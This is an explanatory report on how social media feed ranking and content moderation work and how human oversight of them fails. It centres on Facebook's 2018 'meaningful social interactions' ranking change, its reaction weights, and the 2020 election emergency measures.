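# Human oversight of social media ranking and moderation: how it fails and what improves it

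## How feeds are ranked, how posts are reviewed, and where people check both

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X show text, photos and videos posted by their users, and earn most of their money from the advertising alongside them. Users post far more each day than any staff could review, so every large platform runs two automated systems. One selects and orders the posts each user sees. The other looks for posts that break the platform's rules, such as those on hate speech, nudity or fraud, and removes them or limits their spread. The ranking system uses predicted *engagement*, the measurable ways users respond to a post: viewing, liking, commenting, sharing and spending time on it. The moderation system combines software with *reviewers*, people who decide whether a post, account or advertisement breaks the rules. Most reviewers work for contractors.

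People supervise both ranking and moderation. Some set the software's goals, some approve changes to it, and some review individual posts. How much they can achieve depends on where they intervene as a post moves through these systems.

### From candidates to a feed

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed this path for X from the code that the company, then still Twitter, published in March 2023. When a user opens the feed, software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A quick model thins the pool. A large neural network then takes several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and predicts how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, open the author's profile, watch the video or react against it. A *ranking model* of this kind turns its predictions into one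 number per post:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted chance of one reaction (or, for some signals, an amount such as seconds of viewing), and each w is the weight the platform puts on that reaction. The post with the highest score goes to the top. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Instagram's feed uses the same general form. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Instagram's owner, Meta, adds that the live version also multiplies some groups of terms.

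The weights can change which post ranks first. Twitter's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. If the model gives post A a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B 10% and 2%, then A scores 0.15 + 0.135 = 0.285 and B scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32, so B ranks first. In August 2026 X published a new reply weight of 5. If the like weight stayed the same, A would now score 0.20 and B 0.15, so A would rank first even though the posts and predictions had not changed. The platform sets the weights by judgment, unlike the predictions, which Li and Gao describe as forecasting. Facebook made such a judgment in 2018, when it shifted its ranking toward comments and reshares.

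Setting the weights is therefore the first point at which people can steer the feed, but software can do it for them. At Instagram, staff choose a few "north-star" metrics, and an optimisation program adjusts the weights through live experiments to raise those metrics. Staff now use their judgment to choose the metrics rather than the weights.

That choice is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure used as a target stops tracking what it stood for. Likes roughly indicate enjoyment, but once the ranking rewards them, posts designed to attract likes rise, whether or not anyone is glad to have seen them. Likes were an imperfect measure to begin with. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's prediction that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects habit. For most of the changes they studied,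 their main measure was the number of sessions, or separate visits to the app, which they describe as "the hardest to inflate by re-ordering". That makes it a sensible choice, but it only measures whether people come back, not whether they are better off for it.

A change to the ranking then goes through a *launch review*, where the company decides whether to release it. The main evidence is an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives the change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. Reviewers also check *guardrails*, limits on how far a change may worsen a chosen measure such as revenue or time spent. For example, Instagram released a change that promoted posts where the model predicted viewers would tap "See more". The change raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.63% and lowered time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

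But a launch review measures a change at only one moment. Instagram approved another change based on a 0.066% gain in sessions. Eight weeks later, after the weights around it had been continually retuned, Chen and colleagues could no longer find that gain. Adding a term to the formula is a configuration change that ships within hours, so a system approved in spring may be rather different by summer.

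Before and after scoring, filters drop posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag, and a last step mixes in advertisements. Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code that X released in 2025 backwards from the user's screen and found 13 points where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. At the points with missing pieces, readers of the code can see that X makes a decision but not how it makes it.

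### From a flag to a decision

Platforms find rule-breaking posts mainly through user reports and *classifiers*, programs that estimate how likely a post, account or advertisement is to break a rule and flag those with high scores. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), written by Facebook employees, described how the company handled these reports and flags. Each one created a separate review job, even when two users reported the same post. Software used the job's language, region and suspected violation to assign it to a *review queue*, an ordered list of items waiting for a reviewer. The reviewer could call the post harmless, pass it to a colleague, or take action.

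Facebook's systems could remove a post without a reviewer when they were "near-certain" of a violation, according to *How We Review Content* (2020). For other posts, the order of review matters because a post keeps collecting views while it waits. Meta says it sets that order by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to be a violation.

*Enforcement* is any action a platform takes under its rules: removal, reduced distribution, a warning label, a strike against the account, or a ban. Reduced distribution connects review to ranking, because the platform carries it out by ranking the post lower in the feed. Platforms often use it on *borderline content*, material that is harmful or close to breaking the rules but that the rules do not forbid. A user who disagrees with an enforcement decision can *appeal* by asking the platform to reconsider it. European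 law requires platforms to have staff supervise how they decide appeals.

People take part in this second system when they write the rules, review single posts, hear appeals and measure *prevalence*, which is the share of posts that break the rules, or of views that go to such posts. Counting removals cannot measure prevalence because it leaves out whatever the system missed, so staff draw a random sample and have people label it. Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence (2023) noted in *Evaluating recommender systems*, a study for the British regulator Ofcom, that evaluators need a better way of spotting violations than the platform's existing one, which would already have caught any posts it could detect. Careful human labelling can provide this for a sample, but hardly for the whole platform.

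### Base rates and the size of the job

A hypothetical platform receives 1 billion posts a day, of which 0.1% break a rule. That makes 1 million violations and 999 million harmless posts. Its classifier is right 99% of the time on both kinds, so it catches 990,000 violations, misses 10,000, and wrongly flags 9.99 million harmless posts. About 11 million posts therefore land in the review queue, and only 9% of them are violations. The rest are *false positives*, harmless posts that the classifier flagged. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of violations among all posts, is so low that even a small error rate on harmless posts produces far more false positives than correct flags.

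If a reviewer takes one minute per post and reviews for six hours a day, checking one day's flagged posts takes 183,000 hours, which requires about 30,500 reviewers on duty every day. The platform could instead remove every flagged post without review, but that would take down about ten million harmless posts a day. It could also set a stricter threshold, the score at which the classifier flags a post, which would reduce false positives but let more violations through.

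Real figures are similar. Makhijani and colleagues report that hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11% of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The team then tested the best available classifiers on the same tweets. No threshold caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones, mainly rude tweets that attacked no protected group. The scores were still useful for sorting, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2%. A classifier like that should not remove posts by itself, but reviewers can use it to decide which posts to check first.

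How much reviewers achieve depends on how many there are. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers working down the ranked list and found that the staff numbers the company had reported would prevent about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% would cost an estimated 1.3% of global revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of a technical limit. The estimates are based on one day of text posts and the optimistic assumption that reviewers act soon after posting. However, the simulated review process was deliberately more labour-intensive than the one platforms probably use.

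Review times are also sensitive to small changes in workload. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, moving a queue to a different review site raised the share of reviewers' hours in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. A platform with no spare reviewing capacity will fall behind as soon as reports surge, for example during an election.

Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its content decisions, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board pointed out in December 2022 that even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day. The Board's 99% is hypothetical and refers to the share of enforcement attempts that are correct. The classifier in the invented example classifies 99% of all posts correctly but is still wrong about nine in ten of the posts it flags. Users therefore learn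 very little from a company's claim of "99% accuracy" unless the company says what the percentage is a share of.

### What effective oversight takes

When a reviewer restores a wrongly removed post, the classifier that flagged it is unchanged and will flag the next one like it. To prevent that, someone has to check the system's weights, thresholds, rules and targets. The people who can do so work from averages and may never see the post that was wrongly removed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts both kinds of work as oversight, from reversing a faulty decision to adjusting a system's parameters, but does not count monitoring alone. Under this definition, producing a prevalence estimate is not oversight unless the estimate reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

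They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The first is causal power, which means the person can change the outcome. A stop button that does nothing fails this test, and so does an appeal that nobody with authority reads. The second, which they call epistemic access, is knowing enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies. Time pressure makes this harder, and one minute per post is little time to judge whether a remark in someone else's dialect is a threat or a joke.

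The third condition, self-control, means being able to choose an action and follow through with it. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so dull that attention drifts. Sterz and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output without checking it, which grows when the system is usually right. In the invented queue, most of the classifier's flags are wrong, so reviewers are tempted to dismiss them instead. A reviewer who approved every post would be right 91% of the time but would let through every violation the classifier had caught.

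The fourth condition is fitting intentions, which means the person must want to reduce the risk. The paper's example is a personnel manager who has to invite the strongest candidates and also guard against unfair selection, two duties that sometimes clash. Platforms have a similar conflict between teams. A *safety team* works to reduce harm (Meta calls this work "integrity"), while the company judges a *growth team* by increases in users, engagement or revenue. Growth staff who decide whether a safety change may launch can fail the fourth condition without any ill will, even if they have all the power and information they need.

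The four conditions come from conceptual argument, not from an experiment. Effectiveness is a matter of degree in this account, which does not specify how much is enough. The list is still useful for finding the weak point in an oversight arrangement, because more of one condition does not make up for the lack of another. For example, better dashboards do not help a reviewer who cannot change the threshold.

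Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, add that poor oversight can itself make a recommender system worse. They worry about "cascade" or compound failures, in which several apparently trivial faults build on one another into a serious one. They blame these failures on poor data, poor design and insufficient oversight, and stress that such failures are very hard to spot in a running system. The paper is a short position paper with no experiment, but it cites research in which people overseeing algorithmic decisions gave correct oversight only about half the time, mostly because they put their organisation's goals ahead of principles of responsible AI. That research studied discrimination in algorithmic decision-making, so it doesn't provide an error rate for reviewers or launch reviews, but the main cause it found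 is a failure of fitting intentions.

The mechanism is plausible for social media because ranking and moderation systems both learn from their own results. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how this happens in ranking. The system decides what users see, their reactions become new training data, and small distortions compound. Reviewers' decisions feed back in a similar way, since Facebook has had reviewers spend part of their working time labeling posts to train its classifiers. If tired reviewers start marking a harmless slang word as abuse, the next classifier learns the error and flags more posts with that word, and reviewers who have come to trust the flags confirm them. Someone who checks these decisions one at a time against earlier rulings will find nothing wrong, because each looks consistent with the last.

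## Facebook's 2018 change to ranking by comments and reshares

In January 2018 Facebook gave News Feed, the main feed of its app, a new ranking target called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. The metric awarded points for users' responses to one another, far more for a comment than for a like, and the ranking favoured posts likely to earn many points. Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's safety staff, gave to the US Congress and the press in 2021. They show in unusual detail how people inside the company chose a ranking target, learned of its side effects, and decided which corrections to allow.

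### Why Facebook changed the target

The head of News Feed, Adam Mosseri (2018), announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The feed would favour posts that started conversations and would rank posts from friends and family above those from publishers and businesses. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

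Staff also had a business reason for the change, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and users had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Facebook feared that people would eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the company's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected the growing amount of professional video. Daily users in the United States and Canada also fell from 185 million to 184 million in the last quarter of 2017, according to *Facebook user growth slows, and people are spending less time* (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

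The two reasons seemed compatible at the time. In a training video, an employee argued that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But Facebook now used a single metric for both purposes.

### What the points rewarded

Facebook staff had just over a month to set the weights, Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article based on the leaked documents. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more the people who wrote those posts would post. In the surveys, people cared more about who responded than about how, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, objected that the research seemed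 to leave out the content of the posts and comments.

Under the resulting scale for the first half of 2018, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or word fragments. The published accounts disagree about replies to event invitations, so the invented example below leaves them out.

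| Response | Points each | Post A: a friend's wedding photo | Post B: a rumour that the town will ban fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 likes = 200 | 40 likes = 40 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 20 reactions = 100 | 30 reactions = 150 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | none = 0 | 20 reshares = 100 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 4 comments = 120 | 25 comments = 750 |
| Total | | 224 responses, 420 points | 115 responses, 1,040 points |

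Post B gets about half as many responses as post A but about two and a half times the points, mostly from comments. An insult gets the same 30 points as congratulations of the same length, so a long quarrel under the rumour raises its score.

Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying them by 0.5 if they only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If responses between friends count in full and everyone arguing under post B is a stranger, B falls to 312 points and the wedding photo ranks first. If they all belong to the same local group, B keeps 520 points and still ranks first. The multipliers helped friends' posts, but a heated argument among acquaintances could easily outrank those posts.

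These totals count actual responses, whereas the live ranking used predicted ones.

### The downstream term

The ranking also used what Facebook called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's place in the feed if the model predicted that, after the viewer reshared it, people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

As a simplified example, suppose a viewer's own response to a post is worth an expected 2 points, and there is a 5% chance that the viewer will reshare it to friends, whose responses would add 100 points in total. With full credit for those later responses, the post is worth 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 points. It ranks above a post worth 4 points that nobody would reshare, even though this viewer would probably respond more to the 4-point post.

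Ranking by reshares fitted poorly with the aim of showing people more from friends and family, because the author of a post that has been reshared several times is usually a stranger to the person reading it. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's own researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are shown to people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. He warned that harmful posts could go viral before the company could catch them.

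### What publishers, parties and staff reported

The change worked by the measures that had concerned Facebook. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Staff also found that users trusted material more, and thought it more meaningful, when close contacts had shared it.

Facebook quickly noticed when the MSI metric hurt growth. In April 2018 staff found that relying on it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, according to a November 2019 research note that Metz describes. By the end of September 2018, Facebook had picked 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase visits.

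Complaints about the kind of posts the change rewarded took longer to have an effect. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking things that white people say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti was not a neutral source, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change and wanted it back. But a Facebook researcher checked the pattern that November and found that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments also tended to get more clicks. The same problem appeared across 13 other popular publishers and domains.

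Political parties told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team said the ranking change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%, according to an April 2019 report by two Facebook researchers. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks drew the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, but admitting to more negative campaigning did them little credit, and similar reports came from several countries.

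The right-wing site Breitbart was provocative but still lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, while BuzzFeed lost 13% and ABC News lost 12%. Facebook was showing less content from publishers overall, so a publisher that gained a larger share of that content by provoking its readers could still lose visitors.

Testing before the launch would probably have missed this problem. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company ran three tests of the new scale on a subset of users. An A/B test of that kind shows how users respond to existing posts, but not how publishers and parties will write once the new rule applies to everyone. If their posts become more provocative, users in both the test and comparison groups see them, so comparing the groups misses much of the effect.

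### The angry reaction, from five points to zero

Facebook added the "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions to the like button in 2016. From 2017 each of them counted as much as five likes, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than pressing "like" and so signalled a stronger response. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although each click made the ranking model more likely to show them similar posts.

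In 2018 Facebook cut the value of every reaction to four likes. The next year its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In July 2019 staff began to circulate a proposal to cut the value of several types of reaction to one like or zero. The company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", because the change would have meant treating some emotions as better than others. Another employee had pointed out that posts provoking anger might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Staff raised the idea again later in 2019, but the weights did not change.

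Further research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Evidence of harm was not the only consideration. Metz reports that the staff who prepared the final proposal had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

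After the weight reached zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Their activity on Facebook did not change.

Removing the weight on "angry" reactions probably had little effect on Facebook's metric because users clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have added only about 2.1 billion points to the 63 billion from likes. They mainly affected posts that drew many of them, which were often the harmful ones. Facebook could therefore have removed the weight earlier without lowering its metric much.

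### How proposed fixes fared in launch review

Posts that win comments and reshares by provoking people raise MSI, so a change that limits their spread will usually lower it. Once launch reviewers treated a fall in MSI as a reason to reject a change, they were biased against the changes meant to correct the metric's faults.

Early tests found that reducing the downstream term for posts about civic matters and health also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing but did not think the company "could go broad". She described his condition this way, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The safety team had the knowledge and the intention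 to reduce the harm, but Zuckerberg had the power to act, and he would not accept a material loss of MSI.

Because the fix dropped the downstream term for only two subjects, it also depended on software to recognise posts about them, and that software missed many civic posts in the countries where Facebook most feared violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked Facebook staff note, proposed a month-long test of three changes that did not require software to judge what a post said. These were slowing posts that were moving quickly along a reshare chain, demoting posts that had been reshared at least twice, and dropping the downstream term for all content. The test would run in most of Facebook's highest-risk countries outside the United States and cover 4% of users, with 1% as a comparison group and the rest split between the three changes. The staff intended the changes for crises,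 and planned to judge them by their effects on inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

In August 2021, 16 months after Stepanov put her proposal to Zuckerberg, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely a user was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

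In a second case, staff weakened a fix to get it approved. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", meaning the probability that users would consider a post bad for the world, in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Facebook had surveyed users about posts they had seen and found that they were more likely to rate widely viewed posts as bad for the world. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way and demoted them. The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often.

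The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable material in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent, and the company approved it. In its summary, the team wrote that the first results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The safety team redesigned its own proposal because of the fall in visits, so executives did not need to veto the stronger version. Roose and colleagues do not give the size of the fall, so it is hard to weigh the protection the company gave up against the visits it kept.

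Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. The two cases are consistent with that, since the effect on engagement was one of several considerations, though it could still limit or reshape a fix. Political risk could also stop a fix. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy executives had blocked a plan to tell users when they had interacted with false news, because the executives feared it would mostly reach people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for safety, disputed this and said the tool had worked less well than hoped.

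Even an approved fix could fail because scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered this lack of a limit and found that a few posts reached a billion. If Facebook halved the score of one of those posts because it considered the post harmful, the remaining half a billion points would still put it at the top of the feed.

### Facebook's reply, and the leaked documents as evidence

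Facebook defended the change as a choice to put well-being before time spent. Hagey and Horwitz confirm that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. However, Facebook (2018) attributed a well-known drop from the period, about 50 million hours a day, to earlier changes made in late 2017, including showing fewer viral videos. According to the November 2019 note that Metz describes, MSI also increased revenue and the time users spent looking at News Feed. Total time may have fallen while time in the feed rose, since people also use other parts of Facebook, but the published accounts don't resolve this. A fall in time spent would not show that Facebook gave up growth, because the company had been trying to increase interactions and daily use.

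Facebook also argued that it could not be the main cause of political division. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo sent to staff in autumn 2021, points out that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media use is high. This is a good answer to anyone who calls Facebook the main cause, but it does not address the narrower complaint from Facebook's own researchers that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and led publishers and parties to write more of them. The memo also concedes that the 2018 change made users more likely to see posts from relatives and old classmates with extreme views.

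In May 2020, Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* listed the change among its efforts to reduce the divisive news people saw. That could be true in a narrow sense, because users saw less news of every kind. But Facebook did not mention that its staff had been warning about divisive posts for well over a year.

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He added that the drawbacks of some researchers' ideas would outweigh their benefits. The documents are indeed a selection. Haugen shared more than 1,300 of them, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, an index by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues on the news site Gizmodo. When Gizmodo published the ranking documents, it withheld two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive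 information (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*).

In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's safety staff warns that most of the documents are posts and comment threads from the company's internal network, where anyone could give an opinion on anything. Many of the writers had no part in the decisions they discussed, and the released copies omit names and job titles, so readers often cannot tell an expert from a casual commenter.

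This affects some of the evidence much more than the rest. An anonymous employee's remark that the feed had polarised their mother is weak evidence about Facebook as a whole. A table of weights, an experiment plan or Stepanov's account of her own meeting with Zuckerberg is much stronger evidence of what the company did. Facebook also confirmed to the Washington Post that an "angry" reaction still had a weight of zero. The documents therefore support the firm conclusions that the company knew by 2019 which posts attracted angry reactions, left the weight in place until 2020, and made a wider downstream fix conditional on how much it would reduce MSI.

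Facebook's tests can show that a ranking change altered what people saw, but not that it altered what they believed or how they voted. Outside studies can observe public posts but cannot isolate the effect of the ranking. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but that period started before the ranking change, and the conflict itself could explain the rise. In the United States, Kevin Reuning and co-authors found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts may have doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019. Engadget reported in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* that they said the cause was difficult to establish. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip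 found that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent on many pages, but Nieman Lab, which covered its report, noted that such material might have risen without the change.

Facebook later changed its ranking to show less news and political content. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) examined more than 5 million posts from 40 news organisations and found that the changes made news less visible. This is good evidence that the company's ranking choices affect which posts people see. Measuring how those posts affect users' attitudes requires randomised trials of different ranking rules, which researchers began to run only after the 2018 change had reached all users.

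## The standing of safety teams inside Facebook, 2019 to 2023

By 2019 Facebook's safety staff could show that ranking posts by comments and reshares helped harmful ones spread, but other people decided whether to act on it. How much a safety team achieved depended heavily on whose agreement it needed. Former employees and leaked documents give the most detail on two cases, the preparations for the 2020 US election and the launch of Instagram Reels.

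### Civic Integrity and the people who approved its work

Civic Integrity was the Facebook safety team that worked on misuse of the platform around elections, on politically fragile countries such as Myanmar, and on posts by politicians. It had roughly 300 people in late 2020, according to The Information's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*. Samidh Chakrabarti led the team and reported to Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity.

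The most detailed account of the team's position is *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a leaked draft memo by investigators for a House of Representatives committee. The committee was examining the attack of 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. The investigators interviewed former employees and obtained internal emails. They clearly think Facebook did too little, so the documents they quote are stronger evidence than their conclusions.

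Product teams checked how a proposed safety measure would affect engagement. Public policy staff then judged its "defensibility" and "legitimacy", meaning its public-relations and political risk. The policy department, under Joel Kaplan, had final approval over Civic Integrity's work. It was responsible for both the content rules and the company's relations with governments, so the people ruling on a measure also had to consider whether it would anger the party in power.

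Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who left in December 2020, wrote that he had seen a dozen proposals to measure the quality of posts "diluted or killed", often because they would have hit conservative material harder. In June 2020 Kaushik Iyer, an engineering director who worked on civic integrity, proposed splitting the policy department to separate the two jobs. Chakrabarti argued for this too, and Rosen told him that such talk "did not befit a leader at the company".

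Rosen also wrote in a performance review that Chakrabarti needed "zero drama" in his dealings with other teams. Chakrabarti took this as pressure to stop dissenting. The comment may also have reflected friction between teams, since Civic Integrity had a rocky relationship with the News Feed team and was not popular with other safety teams.

### Emergency measures for the 2020 election

For the election, Civic Integrity developed 63 "break the glass" measures, temporary changes to ranking, groups and enforcement. One demoted each post in proportion to the chance that it broke the rules. If a classifier gave a post a 40% chance of being hate speech, the ranking demoted it by 40%.

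Staff wanted this measure because automatic removal caught so little. Facebook removed posts automatically only at 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the posts it removed broke the rules. One employee estimated that the company caught about 1% of hate speech at this threshold, and that catching even 10% would reduce precision to below 25%. By that estimate, for every 10,000 hateful posts, the strict threshold would remove 100, along with about five harmless posts. Removing 1,000 hateful posts would mean also removing more than 3,000 harmless ones. Demotion makes such mistakes less harmful, because a harmless post loses some of its audience but stays up.

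Civic Integrity could not switch this measure on by itself. Zuckerberg considered it in April 2020 and at first limited its strength because of the likely effect on the MSI metric. He later allowed it at full strength, but only for emergencies. In October he delayed a measure to demote low-quality news publishers because he was concerned about changing which news sources people saw just before the vote.

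Jackson (2024) points out in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the public has descriptions and dates for only 12 of the 63 measures. Those descriptions and dates come from the committee memo, which he helped write. The table shows seven of these 12 measures, along with a limit on group invitations that the investigators dated separately.

| Measure | On | Off | After the attack |
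|---|---|---|---|
| Demote posts in proportion to predicted hate speech or incitement | 20–26 October | 3 December | On again until 25 January |
| Demote posts with keywords for voter-fraud claims | 5 November | 30 November | On again for two other rumours until 30 January |
| Freeze comments in groups with many hateful or violent ones | October | 1 December | On again until 29 January |
| Demote low-quality news and promote high-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | On again from 13 January to 16 February |
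| Slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites | 9 October | 10 December | No relaunch listed |
| Limit each user to 100 group invitations a day | Mid-October | 16 December | On again, later off |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | Never | Made permanent |
| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Never | Made permanent |

By early December Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had fallen back to their pre-election levels, and the company set 8 December as its target date for ending the emergency. It then rolled back at least 34 measures, by the investigators' count. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) puts the number at up to 22, citing an internal spreadsheet.

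Three measures, including the comment freeze, ended early by mistake. Facebook chose not to restore them because the lapse was "not likely to be obvious" and fixing it wasn't "worth the risk". Facebook also discussed a senator's request to keep its protections until Georgia's runoff election on 5 January, but considered the measures to be for national events.

On 6 January users were reporting incitement to violence about seven times as often as in the previous week, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Rioters entered the Capitol shortly after 2 p.m. Riley (2021) reported in *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* that managers approved more restrictions at emergency meetings later that day. Facebook did not bring back some of the other measures until a week later.

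Rosen defended the company in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021). He wrote that Facebook had turned measures off "responsibly and gradually" as warning signs faded and had kept many of them until the inauguration. He also argued that it made no sense to blame Facebook for the attack because of one part of a much larger plan. Facebook also argued that the measures were blunt. For example, slowing every post that had passed through two or more reshares holds back harmless posts as much as dangerous ones.

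### The team's break-up and the "Stop the Steal" groups

On 2 December 2020, while the company was turning these measures off, Rosen announced that Civic Integrity would be disbanded. Its staff joined Central Integrity, a larger organisation under him. Company leaders had been planning the change for months, and Chakrabarti had commented on drafts, so it was not a sudden response to the election. But its timing lost Facebook some goodwill among the staff. Frances Haugen, who worked on the team, recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* that she first contacted Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on the day of the announcement.

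Meanwhile, Facebook groups were spreading the false claim that Trump's opponents had stolen the election. The first "Stop the Steal" group gained more than 360,000 members in under a day before Facebook removed it on 5 November for inciting violence. Copies soon replaced it. Chakrabarti proposed a working group to study the many posts attacking the result. By Chakrabarti's account, Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

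An internal task force studied Stop the Steal groups the following spring and found that Facebook had judged each group separately and so missed the movement connecting them, according to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*. Nearly 43% of the groups had at least five pieces of content that Facebook judged to be violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all political groups. In the largest Stop the Steal groups, 137 people had invited 67% of the members. Facebook replied that the study was the work of one team among many and "not a definitive report".

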